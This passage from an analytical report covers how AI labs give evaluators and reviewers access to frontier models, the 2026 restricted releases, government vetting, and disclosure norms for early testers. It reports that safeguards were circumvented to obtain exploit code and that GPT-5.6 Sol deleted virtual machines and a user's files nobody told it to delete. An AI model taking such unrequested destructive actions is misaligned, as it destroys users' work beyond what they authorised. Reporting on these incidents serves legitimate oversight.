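But this argument covers facts that competitors could use, such as a training method, not a conclusion that a safeguard is weak, and certainly not the tone of a report. The difficult cases are facts that are both secrets and measures of danger. Someone with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that the two overlap, which leads to disputes and cuts. How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an example, because a competitor could learn from the details and the public has good reason to worry about them.

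In such cases, Anthropic's right to decide alone is hard to defend. It knows best which facts would help competitors, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing one, and outsiders can't easily tell which concern led to its decision. An arbitrator who could read both versions would solve much of this problem without making any secrets public.

Under the October terms, the six embedded evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but most of METR's experts can't review the team's evidence before the team publishes.

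### Companies choose their evaluators

A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't replace a strict one with someone friendlier. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose who evaluates them, and experts told Reuters they were worried about this. An evaluator who is too harsh may lose access, as critical analysts and reporters sometimes have.

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company. But it couldn't easily replace the access, since money wouldn't let it read Anthropic's internal reports without permission.

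METR's own list of model evaluations shows how much it depends on cooperation. Of the 15 entries, 12 describe work done in partnership with the developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can also test American companies' models after release, and says it occasionally does so, but it couldn't examine the companies' monitoring systems that way.

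A company can choose its evaluator without trying to secure a favorable verdict. Few organizations have the skills for this work, and a company that sincerely wanted criticism would probably have invited METR. SecureBio also looks like a serious choice. To review the biological and chemical risks in Anthropic's February report, it received the full report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut that review as well, so readers have to take SecureBio's agreement partly on trust.

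Having several evaluators would help more than any assurance about a single evaluator. If three teams had the same access and only one found nothing wrong, readers would notice, and the company would find it awkward to dismiss the other two. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators in its top tier, each publishing its own analysis. It currently has one in that tier, and aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators and protect their independence.

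## Restricted releases in 2026

After an ordinary launch, anyone who doubts the early reviews can soon try the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced several models that most commentators could not use for weeks, or at all, because the models were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The evidence in this section comes from the AI industry, although much of it is the companies' own account of their products.

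### Arguing about Mythos without using it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

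Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million of free use and published some partners' comments with its own results. The partners were well placed to judge, since they could check for flaws in their own software. But the free use gave them a material connection to Anthropic, which had also chosen them.

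Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic reported. They could examine the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, which programmers had already fixed. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will later prove it had the details in April. Outsiders could not tell from any of this how often Mythos raised false alarms.

The most useful outside evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude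 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

Supporters and sceptics both cited this test. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the test supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos's skill at finding vulnerabilities. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, considered the question unsettled because the institute could not tell how Mythos would perform against good defences. A month later Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, published by the security consultancy Airbus Protect, used the same test to urge companies to look past the marketing.

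These readings are compatible. Willison asked whether Mythos was unusually capable, while Quinn asked whether it was as dangerous as Anthropic implied. The test provided much less evidence on Quinn's question. It also did not check the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported in real software, so outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic for that number.

The sceptics' evidence soon went out of date as well. In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck, since two versions with the same 45% chance of finishing an attempt would differ by at least that much about 26% of the time. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anyone relying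 on the April failure couldn't have known about the improvement until the institute published it.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that some people considered the whole release a publicity stunt. Withholding a model can help a company, because outsiders can't try it and be disappointed. RUSI points out that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation. But the repaired flaws and the British tests make it hard to believe that Mythos was only a stunt. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, complained that Anthropic had got everyone worried, but even he said there was "some truth to it".

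The White House soon asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that the model would reach people who would misuse it, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once.

### June and July

The government's role grew quickly over the next few weeks.

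| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary vetting |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers; some US organizations regain Mythos 5 |
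| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol becomes generally available |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

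The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as AsiaOne described, so the public could wait much longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Before this framework was ready, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

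Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious motive to play down the problem, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw any factual basis for the government's action.

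Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The reviews from Fable's first three days, including Willison's, therefore described a slightly different product from the one that returned in July, and nobody could check them in the meantime.

OpenAI's restriction began before launch. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". Parrott (2026) wrote in *Vibe Check* that the staff of Every, Dan Shipper's company, had used GPT-5.6 Sol for about a month before losing access during the government review. Other reviewers apparently kept or gained access, since Durner listed Ethan Mollick among the people with the preview in *GPT 5.6 release*.

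Mythos 5 never had a general release of this kind. On 9 July it was still limited to a narrow set of American organizations, according to Quartz (2026). Citing CNBC's sources, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the government also began approving the partner lists for both companies' cybersecurity programmes in July. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disputed this. In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for access to a later version, Mythos 5.1.

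### What changed once people could use GPT-5.6

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about Sol at length before and after he could use it, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *GPT-5.6* was based only on the system card. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, written a few days after general availability, drew on his own use and dozens of other people's reactions. Early testers posted their views just before the release, though Axios warned in *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) that many of the most enthusiastic worked for OpenAI.

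| Claim before 9 July | Made by | After general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Sol sometimes takes destructive actions nobody asked for | Mowshowitz | Confirmed by users' reports of deleted files |
| Sol is good, but Anthropic's best model is better | Mowshowitz, Shumer | Mostly confirmed, with Sol ahead on some practical work |
| Sol is "world leading in computer use" | Browne | Largely supported by users and OpenAI's tests |
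| Sol has discovered "new math" | Altman | Supported: OpenAI published Sol's proof of the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check |
| Sol scores 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test | Mowshowitz, from OpenAI | Revised: 88.8% for Sol by itself |
| Sol's safeguards are probably robust for now | Mowshowitz | Revised: British testers consistently found ways around them |
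| The White House may treat Sol's safeguards as it treated Fable's | Mowshowitz | Dropped: it allowed the release |

The warning about destructive actions turned out to be the most useful. OpenAI reported in its system card that, in about one in 400 coding tasks, Sol got around restrictions in a way a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one example, Sol couldn't find the three virtual machines a user had told it to delete, so it started deleting three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. After the release, Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and another well-known user described a similar problem. Mowshowitz wrote that his worry had been "borne out", though a few reports can't show how common the problem was.

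Kieran Klaassen of Every had written after early testing that Sol "doesn't do stupid things", but he may have been lucky. If a fault occurs independently in one of every 400 tasks, a person who runs 100 tasks has a 78% chance (0.9975¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. OpenAI could measure rare faults across far more tasks than any reviewer could run, so a careful reader of its system card learned about one that a month of hands-on testing could easily miss. Readers can learn this from a system card only when the company is candid, as OpenAI was here.

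OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mowshowitz compared Sol's 92% with 88% for Mythos, but doubted that the result reflected Sol's general ability. The fuller results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) show that the 92% came from Sol Ultra, a setting that coordinates several copies of the model. A single copy scored 88.8%, less than one point above Mythos 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, a single copy scored 64.6% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which supports Mowshowitz's doubt.

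Early testers more accurately described what Sol was like to work with. Parrott's colleagues preferred it for everyday work they wanted to stay involved in, and gave Fable the large, vague assignments. Mowshowitz reached nearly the same conclusion after the release. Public users added some complaints. One programmer, for example, found that Sol kept stopping and had to be prompted to continue.

Mowshowitz may have been more inclined to notice evidence for his own predictions. Also, for the first few days after release, Sol reasoned one level above the setting users had chosen, so some of the first public reviews described a version that was available only briefly.

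### How this differs from an embargo

Under an embargo, reviews are ready when the company announces a release, but in these cases the announcement came first. OpenAI's claims about Sol were public for 13 days before most people could test them, and the company had promised only that wider access would come "in the coming weeks". Mythos Preview had no date for wider access. Commentators were free to write in the meantime, but most had to start from the companies' own documents, which gave the companies more influence over the framing.

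OpenAI might favour people who will praise it. Government officials worried about hackers have no obvious reason to do the same, but they could favour political allies or shut out companies they dislike. OpenAI did not initially name its roughly 20 approved customers, so readers could not check for either bias. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the approval process was an informal licensing system with no published criteria or right of appeal. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed any permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

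The security reason for an embargo is stronger than any of the usual ones. A model that helps programmers find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker find and exploit it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can start looking for flaws before the people responsible for the software have had time to fix them. Withdrawing the model later won't undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid, so giving defenders a head start could prevent harm.

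OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a full working attack by itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks can't anticipate every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, which was a further reason for caution. It also wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work.

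Even so, OpenAI did not want this process to become "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limited release as a short-term step because it thought this was the best path to wider access, and it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

OpenAI also wanted more customers, but its point about defenders is a good one, because about 20 organizations can't include everyone with software to protect. Mowshowitz similarly argued that releasing Sol quickly would probably make the world safer if it was useful for defence and hard to misuse. Anthropic was more open to a permanent government role. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process, and said the order against Fable had not met that standard.

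None of these security arguments requires excluding independent evaluators. A few vetted testers add little risk compared with dozens of corporate partners, and their findings give everyone else evidence besides the company's claims.

### The interruption of British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had checked them. Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the institute, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). This model was presumably a newer version than those the institute had tested in the spring.

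On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to models, which British officials had worked with the US to preserve. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

His caution seems justified. The institute's April report was the main independent evidence in the debate over Mythos, and it was useful partly because the testers answered to a different government from the one controlling access. If the US government can delay those tests whenever it likes, commentators on the next restricted model may have to rely solely on the company's claims and the government's own, some of which are classified.

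## Disclosure rules for people given early access

Readers can judge a review better if they know how the reviewer got the model and what else the company provided. Reviewers can usually disclose this in a few sentences, without waiting for the company to change anything. AI commentators decide for themselves what to disclose, while medicine, journalism and advertising have written rules. The experiments on whether disclosure works come from outside AI, so they apply here only by analogy.

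### Four sets of norms

Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all outside support for the paper, however old, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months, such as consulting fees, shares, travel and gifts of equipment. They must list a gift even if they are sure it didn't influence them, because editors and readers are supposed to decide whether it matters.

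The committee treats deliberate omissions as misconduct, and a journal can correct or retract the paper. Researchers can face worse consequences outside the journal. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, after the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported that he had left millions of dollars in company payments out of dozens of papers. The reporters could check his disclosures against a public government database of the payments that American drug and device companies must report making to doctors. Readers of AI commentary have no similar database.

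Journalists' codes of ethics emphasize avoiding conflicts of interest over disclosing them. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters to refuse gifts, fees, free travel and special treatment that might compromise them, and to disclose the conflicts they can't avoid. The society can't punish anyone who breaks these rules, though an employer can. Under a strict reading of the code, early access is special treatment, but science reporters have accepted it for a century.

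The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising, and its endorsement rules cover bloggers and video makers as well as film stars. Some AI commentators disclose more than the rules require, often to protect their reputations. Willison (2025) added a list of his income sources to his blog because he considers his credibility "one of my most valuable assets". He credited the idea to the writer Molly White's disclosure page.

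| Norm | What people disclose | To whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals' form | Support for the paper, and relevant ties from the past 36 months | Editors, then readers | Correction or retraction; sometimes trouble with an employer |
| Journalists' codes | Conflicts they could not avoid | Readers | An employer's discipline |
| FTC endorsement rules | Ties that could affect credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect | Anyone who sees the endorsement | Government action against the company, the endorser or an agency |
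| AI commentators' practice | Whatever they choose | Readers | Lost reputation |

### Early access under the FTC's rules

The January 2025 edition of the FTC's rules lists "early access to a product" among the benefits that can be a material connection, along with the chance of winning a prize or appearing on television (FTC, 2025). An endorser has to disclose a connection if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and if a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect it. The endorser only has to give enough detail for people to judge how much the connection matters.

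It is less clear when a review counts as an endorsement. The Federal Register's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) treats a critic's review as an endorsement when a film producer quotes it in an advertisement, even if the critic has no connection to the producer. So an AI company that quotes early testers on its launch page is using endorsements. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 and disclosed that the quoted customers had early access.

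In the FTC's closest example for independent reviewers, a tool company hoping for a mention sends an expensive lathe to a woodworker who makes videos, and the woodworker praises it. The woodworker should disclose that the lathe was free if many viewers wouldn't guess it. By the same reasoning, a blogger who praises a model after an invited preview should probably disclose the invitation. Someone who attacks the model isn't endorsing it, so the rules don't require disclosure, though readers would want to know in that case too. The FTC warns that its staff's guidance can't be definitive because much depends on context.

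Disclosure rules apply to the company as well as the reviewer. Under eCFR's *General considerations*, as of August 2026, advertisers should tell their endorsers to disclose unexpected connections, monitor whether they do, and act if they don't. Public relations firms and other intermediaries can also be liable. Outsiders can't easily check whether AI companies tell testers to disclose. *Disclosing Unexpected Material Connections in Advertising* (2022), a note from the law firm Proskauer, quotes an FTC notice that calls hiding such a connection an unfair or deceptive practice. A company that receives the notice and still hides a connection can face civil penalties.

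The rules also cover products that change after someone has praised them. If a builder praises a house paint in an advertisement and the manufacturer then changes the formula, the manufacturer must ask whether the builder would still use the paint and say the same about it before using the quotation again. The builder's own earlier post can stay up if its date is clear. It seems to follow that an AI company that advertises with a tester's praise for one checkpoint and then releases another must check with the tester before reusing the praise, and that a reviewer can leave an earlier post up if it clearly dates the tests.

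A true disclosure can still mislead readers if it leaves something out. In another of the FTC's examples, a reviewer says they got a 99-cent app for free but doesn't mention being paid $50 for the review. Readers would assume the app was all the reviewer got. An AI reviewer who discloses early access but not a fee would mislead readers in the same way.

In the FTC example that should worry AI companies most, ordinary consumers get a free product and $30 for a review on the seller's website. The FTC says disclosure wouldn't be enough if the consumers believed a negative review might have bad consequences for them. Early testers of an AI model aren't reviewing it on the company's own site, but if they fear that a harsh review will lose them early access to the next model, "I had early access" leaves out the most important fact about their position.

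### What AI commentators disclose

Simon Willison's disclosures on his *About me* page are unusually thorough. He says he takes no money for writing about particular topics. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google's Gemini team, among others, often invite him to preview products under an NDA or embargo, and he often gets free API credits and invitations to events. He says he hasn't accepted payments from companies that sell language models, except for his time at OpenAI's GPT-5 preview. OpenAI required him to keep to the embargo but asked for no other control over what he wrote afterwards.

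He also lists the company that sponsors part of his software work, past support from Mozilla and GitHub, his unpaid seat on the board of the Python Software Foundation, and his consulting work. He discloses that he receives a share of Twitter's advertising revenue, and says he tries not to let it tempt him into posting "engagement bait".

Willison started selling sponsorship in February 2026. Sponsors get a line of text across the top of his blog and a message in his newsletter. He said he had long resisted sponsorship to protect his reputation for independence, but that it made up for some of the income he loses by not having a full-time job. That is a reasonable trade, though readers should check whether his sponsor competes with the company whose product he is reviewing.

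Willison's main disclosure page would not be enough by itself. The FTC says that online disclosures must be unavoidable, and in one of its examples it rejects a disclosure that appears only in a television show's closing credits. A separate page is even easier to miss. But Willison also discloses gifts, such as a free ticket from Microsoft to a GitHub conference, in the posts they relate to. His main omission is the gifts' dollar value, so readers can't tell whether the free credits are worth $50 or $5,000.

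Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, lists every source of his financial support since 2008 in *Disclosure Statement*. The newsletter has provided more than 90% of his income since the start of 2024, and a magazine paid him around $3,000 in 2023. Readers can see that no client provides much of his income. But the list can't show early access, because that isn't income.

Ethan Mollick discloses early access in his reviews but not on his blog's standing page, *Welcome to One Useful Thing*. There he says that he writes every post himself and asks AI for feedback only once he has a complete draft, but he doesn't mention AI companies. He opens *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, his review of Fable 5, by saying that he had early access.

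Mollick also tells readers how closely he checked the model's work. Fable took nine and a half hours to build him a program for analysing research data. He spent an hour with the results, found some errors, and said there were probably more. This may be more useful to know than how long he had the model, since a reviewer could have a model for a month and never check its work closely.

Zvi Mowshowitz often relies on documents and other people's posts, so much of his disclosure is showing where his material came from. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to OpenAI's published system card, which he discussed four days after launch. In his review of Astra the following week, he labelled the OpenAI employees he quoted so readers could discount their enthusiasm. He also recommended an ultraviolet lamp and noted that the recommendation was not sponsored.

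The media company Every usually tells readers how long its staff have used a model. *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Our Favorite Model to Collaborate With* (Parrott, 2026) says when the staff lost access, so readers can work out that nobody there tested any changes from the last week or so before release. Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World* says that seven people tested the model for about a week. The same page advertises a "Fable 5 Camp" for paying members on 12 June, so Every had a reason to want people excited about Fable whether or not Anthropic gave it anything.

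Android Authority, a technology news site, puts a notice at the top of its pages that it may earn a commission from links to shops. The notice appears above Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but readers can't learn from it how the story came about. The story is mostly about other people's early access, and Keverenge doesn't claim to have had any. Casey Newton's disclosure in Platformer that his boyfriend works at Anthropic is much more helpful, because that relationship could affect what he writes about AI.

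### Eight reviews of two releases

The table compares eight reviews, five of Fable 5 and three of GPT-6.2, mostly by well-known writers. The sample is small and not random. Besides the reviews already mentioned, it includes Vo's *Claude Fable 5 review*, Forward Future's *My week with Fable*, 数字生命卡兹克's Chinese review of GPT-6.2, and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

The table covers only statements in the free, opening part of each written page. A dash means that no such statement appears there, though one may appear in a paywalled section, a video or a later passage.

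| Review | Early access | Time with the model | Payment | Version tested | Company review of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Willison | None | About 5.5 hours | Pays $100 a month for his plan | Released model | — |
| Fable 5, One Useful Thing | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Fable 5, Every | Yes, from the dates | About a week | — | — | — |
| Fable 5, Vo | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Fable 5, Forward Future | Implied | A week | — | Says Anthropic will update the system prompt | — |
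| GPT-6.2, 数字生命卡兹克 | Yes, in a staged test | Unclear | — | An upgraded model before launch | — |
| GPT-6.2, Willison | — | — | Names the blog's sponsor | Models' API names and effort settings | — |
| GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz | — | — | — | — | — |

Most early testers made their early access fairly easy to see, but only some said how long they'd had it. None of the eight said whether the model's maker had paid them or seen the text before publication. They were probably being less secretive than this suggests. When Mollick reviewed GPT-5, he wrote that he takes no money from AI companies and never shows them his posts in advance. If that was still true in June, it would supply both missing disclosures in his case, but only for readers who remembered a post from ten months earlier.

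The missing version information matters more. Forward Future complained that Fable asked too many questions before starting work, but added that Anthropic had promised to fix this by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Readers could therefore treat the complaint as provisional. In its subheading, Android Authority repeated OpenAI's suggestion that late changes might explain the complaints about GPT-6.2. If every reviewer had given the date of their last test, readers could have quickly seen which complaints those changes might explain.

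Whether reviewers pay for a model can also affect what they notice. Willison calculated that on Fable's first day he used $110.42 worth of tokens on his $100-a-month subscription, $99.26 of it on a single project. An early tester with free credits would have less reason to add up the cost. Free use doesn't necessarily make reviewers forget about money, since Mollick warned readers that Fable used tokens very quickly. But Willison's figure is much easier to compare with a budget.

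Willison liked Fable about as much as the early testers did, calling it "something of a beast", though he also found it slow and expensive. His review is some evidence that early access didn't cause their enthusiasm. But it is only one review, and he isn't a complete outsider, because Anthropic has given him previews of other products.

### Does disclosure work?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people who get the advice. Students guessed the value of jars of coins. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from another student who had examined it up close. The guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

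| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice they got, compared with about $3 below without disclosure. But the advisers had raised their advice by about $4, so the guesses still ended up higher. With disclosure, the advisers earned more and the guessers earned less.

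Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected the guessers to discount their advice, and others may have felt that exaggerating was less wrong after a fair warning. Someone reviewing an AI model could easily feel the same after writing "I had early access" at the top of a post.

Unlike AI reviewers, though, these student advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they earned money directly by misleading people. A commentator who oversells a model will hear complaints from readers for weeks. In a later experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), disclosure led to less biased advice when investors could also punish the adviser. Readers who notice that a commentator is biased can punish them by unsubscribing.

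Advisers in the coin experiment also couldn't refuse the conflict. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, the prospect of disclosing it made them more likely to avoid it. This deterrent effect may be the best argument for disclosure in AI. A reviewer who would be embarrassed to admit that a company paid for a trip can turn the trip down, but would lose much more by turning down early access itself.

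Disclosure can put pressure on the person who hears it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but were more likely to follow the advice, partly because refusing would suggest that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when people could decide in private, so it should be much weaker for those who read a review at home.

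When a conflict of interest is disclosed, expert readers sometimes discount the work too much or not at all. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded its trial as when the government had. The doctors penalized rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones, so disclosure made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good research from bad. By analogy, disclosing early access may lead readers to dismiss careful reviews along with careless ones.

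A larger experiment found that disclosure had almost no effect on ratings. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose whether reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal saw the authors' disclosure forms. Reviewers who saw the forms rated the papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.70 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps most of the disclosed ties were harmless, or the reviewers didn't know how much to adjust their ratings for a consulting fee.

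Disclosure seems to work best when readers can compare the review with another source. In a 2011 follow-up to the coin study, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Someone deciding whether to pay for Fable could make a similar comparison by reading an early tester's review alongside Willison's.

### A model disclosure

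This invented example covers the main points that the eight reviews left unclear:

> The company invited me to test this model for six days, under an embargo that ended at launch. It gave me about $400 in free use, paid me nothing and did not see this review before publication. I tested a preview version, last used it three days before launch and have not tried the released model. I have had early access to two of the company's earlier models and would like early access to future ones.

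Reviewers are least likely to write the last sentence, because it means admitting to a motive rather than a gift. It also helps readers understand why a review might be soft even when the reviewer wasn't paid. If an NDA still prevents the reviewer from reporting something, they should say that too, as METR does when a company has cut its evidence.

Readers would still have to trust that the disclosure was true, since nobody publishes a record of what AI companies give reviewers. They also couldn't tell whether the reviewer had left out a complaint. Above all, they couldn't tell who was not invited, and the reviewer probably wouldn't know either. In the earlier example of 20 honest reviewers, inviting only the five most enthusiastic raised the average score from 5.5 to 9.2. The average would still be 9.2 if all five truthfully published this disclosure.

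## Other ways to arrange access

The proposals in this section would change the access arrangement itself, rather than only disclose it. They differ on who chooses the recipients, who pays, what the recipients may test, for how long, and who controls publication. Although the proposals are about AI, nobody has measured how any of them would affect commentary on a release. The case for them rests on problems at earlier launches and on experience in other fields.

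| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What they may test | For how long | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual company preview | The company | The company, through free use | An unreleased version | Days or weeks | The reviewer, once the embargo lifts, except for anything under an NDA |
| Embargo that permits outside comment | The company picks the reviewers, who pick the experts they consult | The company, through free use | An unreleased version | Days or weeks | The reviewer, once the embargo lifts |
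| Same start for everyone at release | Nobody | Reviewers, unless the company gives them credits | The released model | As long as it is on sale | The reviewer |
| Independent intermediary | The intermediary | Public or industry money | Released or unreleased models, sometimes with internal data | One project, or continuing | Left for consultation |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Testers choose themselves | Testers, unless someone subsidizes them | The released model, including its safeguards | As long as it is on sale | The tester, who reports dangerous flaws to the company |
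| Minimum conditions for safety evaluators | Usually the company | Left open | Anything from the model's answers to its internal workings | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, under the EU's code | Left open |

### Permission to ask around

Medical journals let reporters show an embargoed paper to outside experts who accept the same embargo, and in 2011 the FDA promised to allow this too. An AI company could do the same by adding a sentence to its embargo terms.

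This permission matters most when reviewers find something they can't judge. Suppose a programmer testing an unreleased model notices that it gives confident advice about drug doses. A pharmacist could probably tell within minutes whether the advice was dangerous. If the programmer isn't allowed to ask one, they have to leave the advice out of the review or publish it without knowing whether it's right.

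The company would have to decide whether the pharmacist could use the model or only read its answers. The pharmacist could spot a mistake by reading the answers, but would need to ask the model more questions to find out how common such mistakes are. The company could give each reviewer a guest account for someone else to use, which would also give access to a few people the company hadn't picked.

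Reviewers might use the same permission to consult each other, so they should write down their verdicts first to keep them independent.

The change would be easy to make, but it probably wouldn't achieve much on its own. Few of the health stories described earlier quoted an outside expert, although reporters are usually free to call one. The company would also still choose the reviewers, who would hope to get its next model early.

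### The same start for everyone

A company could instead give reviewers access when its customers get it, much as Regulation FD makes companies share important news with all investors at the same time. The company couldn't use early access to favour its admirers, and reviewers wouldn't have to worry about losing it. Reviewers would also test the same model customers use, which would avoid disputes like the one over GPT-6.2's last-minute changes.

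The drawback is that the first reviews would be hurried, and mostly by people who write fast and can afford heavy use. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) recommends that companies subsidize researchers' use of their models, because thorough testing is expensive. The same subsidy could help reviewers, but if the company decides who gets it, the selection effect returns.

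Publishing the system card before the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would reduce the rush, but it would also leave the company's account unchecked for longer.

Safety evaluators need access before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that withholding access until release minimizes security risks and saves the company's staff time. But the public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and usage limits can stop evaluators from running enough tests for statistically meaningful results. If they do find a dangerous capability, the public already has access to it. A late product review does much less harm, mostly because some readers pay for a subscription they regret. A company could therefore reasonably give safety evaluators early access and make product reviewers wait.

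### Letting someone else choose

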